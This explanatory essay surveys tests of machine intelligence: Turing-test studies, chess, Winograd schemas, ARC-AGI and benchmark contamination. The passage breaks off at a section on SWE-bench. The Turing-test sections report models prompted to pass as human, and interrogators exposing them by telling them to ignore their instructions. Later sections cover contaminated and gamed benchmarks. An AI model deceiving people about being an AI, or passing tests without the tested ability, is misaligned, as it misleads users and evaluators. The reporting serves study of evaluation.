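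In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that simple questions were enough to expose the program. He asked an online version, which may have been older than the contest entry, whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It replied that it couldn't choose right now. It also suggested that a camel had three legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, agreed that the contest's conditions had "made it simpler" and saw no scientific breakthrough.

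### Language models against real people

Language models could do much more than produce stock replies, but early tests of them often used a weaker design, in which each player talks to only one partner. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a model. In a two-party game, a player who calls every partner human will be wrong about every machine, even a poor one. A three-party test prevents this by making the interrogator choose between a person and a machine. In some three-party tests, interrogators still identified models easily. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time.

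In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; preprint 2025), Jones and Bergen reached the opposite result with newer models. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages each.

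The models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt explained the game, told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and other facts that participants would know. The persona prompt also told the model to play a shy 19-year-old who followed internet culture, used slang, wrote short replies and didn't know much. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. Their software delayed each message according to its length and the length of the one before, so that fast replies would not reveal the machine.

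The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine over the person. If they could not tell the two apart, the figure would be about 50%.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
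| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%. This criterion is open to the objection Hayes and Ford made to Turing's game, that interrogators who weren't trying would produce the same result. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they could detect at least a crude program. Some of those who chose ELIZA did so because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude.

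The check also allows a rough comparison with Eugene Goostman. Judges in 2014 could call both witnesses human or both machines, but their score sheets suggest which one they would have picked as the human. Three judges rated Eugene more human than the person, and seven rated the two the same. If those seven had split evenly, Eugene would have won about 22% of its games. The two tests had different judges and human witnesses, but there is no sign that Eugene was much more convincing than ELIZA.

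GPT-4.5 had the opposite problem, because interrogators chose it too often. They judged it to be the human 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the real person just as often. Strictly speaking, the model was therefore distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ from one another too, and that some would regularly beat others at seeming human. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

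Turing had imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the actual games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Weintraub had suggested much the same approach in 1991. These methods may have worked in themselves, or skilful interrogators may have happened to choose them.

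Interrogators also took ignorance as a sign of humanity, just as Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare had counted against her. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. A model that displays everything it knows is therefore likely to lose, and the persona prompt told the models not to do so. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. The result is strong evidence that these models could pass for people in short chats, but much weaker evidence about their reasoning, which few interrogators tested.

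### Who earned the pass

The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, so some of the credit may belong to the people who wrote it. Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed, even though they depended on the prompt. Every AI system needs instructions from somebody, and Weizenbaum wrote all of ELIZA's. Without a prompt, a language model would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and Jones and Bergen don't think that would change the conclusion.

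The prompt and the model both affected the results. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 scored almost the same. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points but LLaMa's by only 18, so GPT-4.5 was better at playing the part. GPT-4o's 21% may reflect its prompt more than its ability, since it never received the persona in this study. In an earlier two-party test with a persona, people judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time.

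The models did not show that they could work out for themselves how to seem human. The basic prompt told them that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, but with it they failed to fool the students. Jones and Bergen accept that this matters. Bergen told the university that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

In a Finnish experiment in May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. It produced a persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35, with instructions to seem ordinary and not intelligent or helpful. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and forgotten details, and warned against lists, textbook structure and constant friendly approval. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's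 answer.

The researchers had predicted that Finnish judges would catch the model, partly because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training. In the final verdicts of 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This suggests that a newer model can write its own part, although the researchers still asked for a prompt and matched the length of the answers. The sample is too small to show that judges had no advantage. The test score, right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by all verdicts, was 0.03, with a margin of error from about −0.30 to 0.36. If every judge had made a choice, a score of 0.36 would mean that 68% were right. The experiment also had no crude program like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch one.

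The Finnish results are also relevant to the charge that models win by superficial tricks such as slang. Jones and Bergen concede that style played a part, but reply that tricks alone aren't enough, because a model has to seem "more human than half of the real people" it competes with. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a vaguely plausible imitation would pass, but it assumes that a trick that makes a machine plausible won't also make it more convincing than a person.

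In a test in Finland, casual language sometimes led judges to mistake a language model for a person. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The person recommended, in careful Finnish, taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model wrote casually and left out a comma, and for those reasons the judge took it to be the human. But judges who asked about personal experience, or tested known weaknesses of language models, were right somewhat more often than they were wrong.

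### Longer chats and better judges

Because five minutes split between two witnesses leaves little time to identify the machine, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 new participants from Prolific, in which all 396 games lasted 15 minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models used the persona prompt, and both passed again.

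GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. As *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) notes, this makes it impossible to tell whether the lower score came from the new model or the longer game. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison. Its score among Prolific participants fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games, a drop that could be due to chance. Longer chats may help interrogators a little, but even with triple the time they could not reliably identify the person.

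The choice of interrogators may matter more. With the basic prompt, both models passed on Prolific by Jones and Bergen's criterion, since neither scored significantly below 50%, but both failed with the students. The students shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about slang or places to eat lunch, but they did better with nearly every kind of question. Interrogators' knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots made no consistent difference. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests try recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying for correct answers and telling interrogators how they did after each round, none of which their own study included. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* proposes a test with a preliminary quiz and bonus payments.

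Judges who know a particular way of life well may find gaps that don't show up in a general conversation. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test in which the judges were rock climbers. The model's facts were accurate and it used climbing slang fluently, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

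## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence

The result of a conversation test depends on who asks the questions and how hard they try. Other milestone tests don't need a judge, because a chess program wins or loses and a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong. But whoever proposes such a test still has to argue that only something with general intelligence could pass it. Researchers made versions of that argument for chess in the 1950s, for working out what pronouns refer to in 2011, and for puzzles on coloured grids in 2019.

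### Chess

Chess appealed to early AI researchers because the rules are simple but playing well is hard. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". A player typically has about 35 legal moves and the opponent has about as many replies, so there are soon more possibilities than a computer of the time could examine. A good player has to know which few lines of play deserve attention, and Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a program to need similar judgement. Their program proposed moves that served goals such as protecting the king or controlling the centre.

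In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It was much less selective about which moves to examine than expected. For each possible move, Deep Blue considered the replies, the answers to those replies and so on, usually to a depth of about 12 single moves and further in forcing lines such as exchanges. It gave the position at the end of each line a numerical score, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

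With 35 choices at each move, there are 35¹², or about 3 × 10¹⁸, possible lines of play over twelve single moves. At 200 million positions a second, the speed usually quoted for Deep Blue, examining them all would take more than 500 years. But a program can skip most of them. Once it finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can drop that move without checking the other replies. In the best case, this leaves about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, lines, which would take under 20 seconds.

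Deep Blue's chips scored the positions where its search stopped by recognizing about 8,000 features, such as weak pawns and exposed kings. Engineers advised by grandmasters set most of the features' weights by hand. This knowledge was built into the hardware and was useless outside chess. The search method applied to other two-player games, but programmers had known about it for decades.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in a 1997 review in *Science* that competition and commerce had taken precedence over using chess for science. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.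 He thought that Deep Blue's need for millions of times more computation than a human player showed how little anyone understood about intelligence. He wanted tournaments to put severe limits on computing power.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) group chess with draughts and Go in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* as problems that AI solved without greatly changing the field, although some of the techniques proved influential. They add that nobody thought these games essential to an intelligent agent, since most intelligent people play them badly. That claim is easier to make now that Deep Blue has beaten Garry Kasparov, as it did in 1997. Newell, Shaw and Simon had earlier seen chess as a route to the centre of human thought, because they couldn't see how a machine would play well without something like human judgement. They had assumed a false-pass rate close to zero (in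 Bayes' rule, the probability that a machine without such judgement would still play well), but Deep Blue showed that the rate was higher.

Later chess programs learned much more for themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to reach superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting only with the rules. The method was more general than Deep Blue's, but it needed a separate network for each game, and AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess.

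### One word and a pronoun

Working out what a pronoun refers to looked like a better test because almost everyone does it without effort. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about why a council might refuse a permit. The example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He argued that it would be easier to mark than the Turing test and harder to fake.

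Pairing the sentences kept many tricks from working. Each question used one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, and asked what the pronoun referred to. A program that always picked the noun nearest the pronoun would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it would average 50%. A program that relied on any other clue not involving the changed word would also average 50%.

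Levesque added rules to stop the changed word from giving the answer away. He excluded the pair "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic", because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. He also excluded a pair in which a racing car passes a school bus because it is going so "fast" or so "slow", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

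Such pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the set researchers usually used had only 273 sentences. That was still enough to distinguish people, who got about 95% right, from programs that were guessing.

Programs did poorly on the Winograd Schema Challenge for several years. It was run as a competition only once, in 2016, when the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% that November.

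The programs that succeeded were language models, which had learned from very large collections of text to predict missing words. One way to use such a model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which version the model rates as more probable. It should rate "The trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too large" above the version in which the suitcase is too large. Researchers then adapted these general models to the test by training them further on similar problems. Sakaguchi and colleagues used about 44,000 problems written by online workers.

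Some of the sentences were easier than Levesque had intended. Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 could be solved using word associations. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so these sentences alone cannot explain a score of 90%. But when Elazar and colleagues changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring, similar models performed significantly worse.

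Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the challenge did not show common sense. Two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to develop the test and had assumed that a computer would need the same knowledge a person uses. A model trained on pronoun problems might correctly interpret "it" in a sentence that depends on small things fitting into large containers, but be unable to use that fact to follow a story or plan how a robot should load a box. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques instead of work on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he achieved his 72.5% score.

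The argument about the test in "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" still holds, but its evidence that language models lacked common sense was a list of blunders by systems from 2022 and earlier. The paper also acknowledged that Elazar's experiments covered only models given extra training on similar problems, not newer ones that had done without it. The pretraining behind the 2019 results later produced chatbots that could do far more than interpret pronouns. The defeat of the challenge was therefore an early sign of a method that, unlike Deep Blue's, transferred to other tasks, although nobody could have known that from a score of 90%.

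### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at one task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Deep Blue relied on the first method, and AlphaZero, which trained on 44 million games, relied on the second. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new situations differed from that experience.

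His full formula uses the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can compute in general. A simplified form is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalizing is close to 0 if the training already contains the solution, and close to 1 if the training gives almost no help. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, and that skill counts as 1. The first had 10 units of knowledge and experience, and its training left most of the problem unsolved, for a difficulty of 0.8. It gets 0.8 ÷ 10, or 0.08. The second had 1,000 units, and its training covered nearly every case, for a difficulty of 0.1. It gets 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0001. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but on Chollet's measure the first is 800 times as intelligent on this task.

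Chollet released a set of puzzles with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, that was meant to keep built-in knowledge and experience low. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that things hold together as objects, along with some basic geometry. Here is a small made-up puzzle in the same format, where 0 is a black square, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

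```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
input      output      input      output      input      output
1 1 0 0    2 2 0 0     1 1 0 0    1 1 0 0     0 1 0 1    ?
1 0 0 0    2 0 0 0     1 0 0 0    1 0 0 0     0 1 0 1
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 1 1    0 0 2 2     0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1    0 0 0 1     0 1 1 1    0 2 2 2     1 0 0 1
```

In the first example, the L-shape in the corner turns red and the single square stays blue. The rule could be that shapes in the top left turn red, or that L-shapes do, or that shapes of three or more squares do. In the second example, the same L-shape appears in the same place but stays blue, which eliminates all three rules. The grid now also contains a larger shape, which turns red. The simplest remaining rule is that the largest shape turns red. In the test grid, the largest shape is the column of four squares on the right, so the answer is the same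 grid with 2s in that column.

Memorized answers don't help with a new puzzle like this, and two examples are far too few for ordinary statistical training. Real puzzles can have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, and the solver must get every square right.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person takes about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI. People's scores depend on who is tested. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the two people who first tested the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set.

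The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles. The winning program had a library of hand-written operations and tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. This approach resembled Deep Blue's and remained dominant for three years. In 2024 the leading contestants trained neural networks a little further on each puzzle's examples before answering, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.

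In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a general model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, overtook the programs built specifically for the ARC-AGI puzzles. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, along with much other data, but had not built it only for them.

Much smaller systems can also solve many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It trained only on the puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and solved 44% of the public evaluation set. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The network cannot read a sentence or play a game, so scoring 44% on ARC-AGI-1 evidently doesn't require much general ability.

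ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as its predecessor, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another, and people need about five minutes for each. More than 400 untrained people tested the puzzles. ARC Prize describes the set as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average tester solved about 60%. The two-person requirement is not very strict. With ten testers per puzzle, each with only a 30% chance of solving it, at least two would succeed about 85% of the time. A model that scores 75% therefore does better than the average tester but well below the testers' combined result.

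The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. General models improved faster. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by late December the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles, for under $8 each, by adding its own prompts and code to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A year later, contest systems had nearly caught up with general models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

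By then it was hard to distinguish systems built for the test from general models. Frieder's contest entry, for example, used a general, open language model with 176 billion parameters, which had to be compressed to run offline on four modest graphics cards. The surrounding software and some of the extra training were specific to the contest.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also suggests that developers achieved some of the progress on the first two versions through training data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or its colour code. This suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training, though not that it had seen the private ones. A developer wouldn't need the private puzzles, because a model can invent similar ones, solve them, have a program check the answers and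 train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something it has practised. The benchmark score does not account for this practice, which Chollet's formula would count as experience.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and uses a few keys and sometimes a pointer. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 private. It made the private games different from the public ones so that practising on the public set would be less useful.

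Scoring depends on efficiency as well as success. The score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the machine used, squared. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine needed 20, the machine gets (10/20)², or 25%. With 100 actions it would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and a machine can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure. A score of 25% can therefore come from a system that solves every game in twice as many actions as a person, or from one that plays as efficiently as a person but gets stuck early in most games.

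The launch scores were too low for that ambiguity to matter. In a five-level game, a machine that finished only the introductory level, and did so as efficiently as a person, would score about 7%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall. ARC Prize had tested each game on ten members of the public and required at least two to finish it on first sight. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%.

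The software around a model, often called a harness, affected scores unusually strongly. In an early experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize took this as evidence that harnesses mostly captured their designers' understanding of the games they had seen, and it excluded specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard.

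This explanation became less convincing over the summer. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The model did this once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long, changes that gave it no information about the games. In August NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September also depended on keeping its earlier reasoning. That run cost about $19,000, while its run with ARC Prize's standard software cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%.

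The later results, from ARC Prize's results page and from Faisal, show how far each version had fallen by early December 2026:

| Version | Released | Typical human time | Best contest system | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds a puzzle | 55.5% (2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes a puzzle | 91.25% (2026) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes a game | 72.56% (2026) | 100% with reasoning preserved, 81.2% with standard software |

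Among general models on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%. The contest systems, which ran offline, reached 72.56%, up from the winning score of 12.58% in the 2025 preview contest. The preview winner used a network that learned which actions would change the picture, and otherwise relied heavily on trial and error.

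### Does the method matter?

Many people would say that how a system solves a task doesn't matter as long as it solves it. Someone who wants a strong chess move has no reason to care that Deep Blue found it by examining billions of positions. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) defend a broader version of this view in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that researchers should measure how well a system performs across many tasks instead of trying to measure intelligence, which has no agreed definition. They compared models' ARC scores with their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that a model with a higher ARC score was not necessarily the one users preferred.

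ARC is a poor guide to which chatbot people will like, but Chollet didn't design it for that. Users' votes on chatbots also depend on tone and format, and most everyday requests resemble things a model has seen many times. Chollet's measure should matter most for tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

Dhar and colleagues argue against fixed sets of test tasks with an example in which three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter, and that engineer's robot fails at polo. Chollet would agree with their argument. The engineer they favour designs for all three sports from the start. But if the next sport is tennis, the three earlier scores won't show how well that robot will do unless something is known about how it learned to play. Even someone who cares only about results therefore needs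 to consider the method when making this kind of prediction.

Chollet's view is hard to apply in practice because nobody outside the companies can calculate the denominator of his formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game but not what it learned beforehand. By that measure Astra is more efficient than most people, since ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. By cost it is much less efficient. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they solved. Including everything the model read in training would make the comparison even worse for Astra. ARC Prize's best answer is that its private games are unlike the public ones, so earlier experience should help less. This makes Astra's result much better evidence of adaptability than the same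 score on ARC-AGI-1 would be, but it still doesn't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense.

Unlike Deep Blue, the models that beat ARC-AGI-3 can also do many other things. In discussing the 2026 results, ARC Prize pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and said that such work draws on the same abilities as its games, including planning and exploration. But success at the games did not have to come first, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when it got the low ARC-AGI-3 scores that puzzled OpenAI. ARC Prize now plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

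## Right answers reached without the tested ability

A system can pass a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to test. The wording of a question may give away the answer. The system may have seen the answer in training, or its developers may have trained it specifically on the test's format. It may also produce output that satisfies the grader without doing the task.

### Clever Hans

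In the early 1900s, the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read, work out the day of the week for a given date and recognize musical notes. In September 1904, a commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, concluded that nobody was using tricks. Hans could answer even when someone other than von Osten asked the questions.

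In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing each of the horse's supposed abilities both when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
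|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the last column to chance. In the calendar tests, Hans gave the right weekday for four of 14 dates when the questioner didn't know it, but the horse's keeper was there and knew the days for those four dates.

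Pfungst next looked for how the answers reached the horse. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier series with smaller blinders had been misleading because Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, but in only 24% of the 25 in which he had certainly not seen the questioner. Counting the doubtful trials as blind, as von Osten did, would have made Hans appear to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

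The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up, usually without knowing it. The movement was often too slight for onlookers to notice, but Hans was remarkably good at reading people. He went wrong if a questioner suppressed the movement, and Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making it on purpose.

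### Cues in the test items

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a program that recognized horses in photographs relied on a line of text, which appeared in the corner of many of the horse pictures in its training set and named their source. When the researchers removed the text, the program no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the program classified the picture as a horse.

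Tests of language inference have subtler cues. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large test of this kind, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The workers fell into habits. For example, one worker who was given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote a contradiction by saying that she was not taking money for them, and a neutral sentence by adding that she was supporting her family.

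Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect of these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only which words and pairs of words occur in it. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to another sentence, so without cues in the hypothesis the classifier would be right about a third of the time. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of a similar test. The researchers then rescored the best inference systems of the time on only the items that the classifier had got wrong. The systems did much worse, though still far better than chance, which showed that the cues accounted for some of their original scores but not all.

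Pfungst showed that Hans depended on the cue by removing it while still asking the question. This experiment removed the question and kept the cue, so it supports a different conclusion. A classifier that succeeds on half of each item shows only that the cues would be enough for a high score. A model that scores well on the whole items may or may not have used them. To find out, researchers need to test the model on items without the cue, such as the ones the classifier got wrong, or on pairs like Levesque's pronoun sentences, which he designed so that most cues would fail on one sentence in each pair.

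*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that "not", "nobody" and "never" remain strong signs of a contradiction in SNLI. It also reports that giving less weight to items with obvious cues during training changed accuracy on the standard test by only 0.2 percentage points. The standard test contains the same cues, so this result is a poor guide to whether the method worked.

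Replacing the human writers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes an experiment in which three models, including GPT-4, wrote new hypotheses for SNLI's premises. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, so the models' writing followed even more regular patterns than the workers'. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's sentences than on those written by people, which suggests that the models share some of these patterns. A benchmark written by a language model may therefore favour systems that have learned the same patterns.

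### Answers in the training data

Removing cues from a test doesn't help if the answers were in the model's training data. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, where benchmarks and their solutions often appear. One way to detect this contamination is to rebuild the test with new items and compare the scores, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on GSM8k, a widely used set of school word problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of the same kind that no model could have seen. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had trained on it. The leading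 models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst affected still solved many of the new problems.

A little algebra helps in reading such gaps. Suppose a model has memorized a share *m* of the old test and always gets those items right, and that it can solve a share *a* of everything else. Its score on the new test is *a*, and its score on the old one is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. Then:

gap between old and new = *m* × (1 − *a*)

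On these assumptions, a model that scores 72% on the new test and 80% on the old has memorized about 29% of the old items (0.08 ÷ 0.28). A model that scores 40% and 48% has the same gap but has memorized only about 13% (0.08 ÷ 0.60). A model that can solve 97% of new problems would show a gap of only three points even if it had memorized the entire old test. The leading models' small gaps are therefore weak evidence that they had never seen GSM8k. But their high scores on the new test are good evidence that they could do school arithmetic, whether or not they had memorized the old one.

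Altering old test items takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the names had a small effect, but every model they tested did worse when they changed the numbers. They also inserted a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis, and scores fell by up to 65%. Memorization can explain some of the loss from new numbers, though new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The extra clause reveals a different weakness, a tendency to use every number in the problem, which could come from training on many problems where every number matters.

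Those models are now far out of date, but the best models of late 2026 still lose points under a related test, though fewer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Some of that drop may come from random errors rather than from the variants. A model that erred at random on 3% of attempts would get five out of five right only 86% of the time.

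### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination became hard to ignore in programming tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before anyone fixed the bug, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works without breaking anything else. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 with software engineers who filtered out unfair problems, and AI developers used it when announcing new models.

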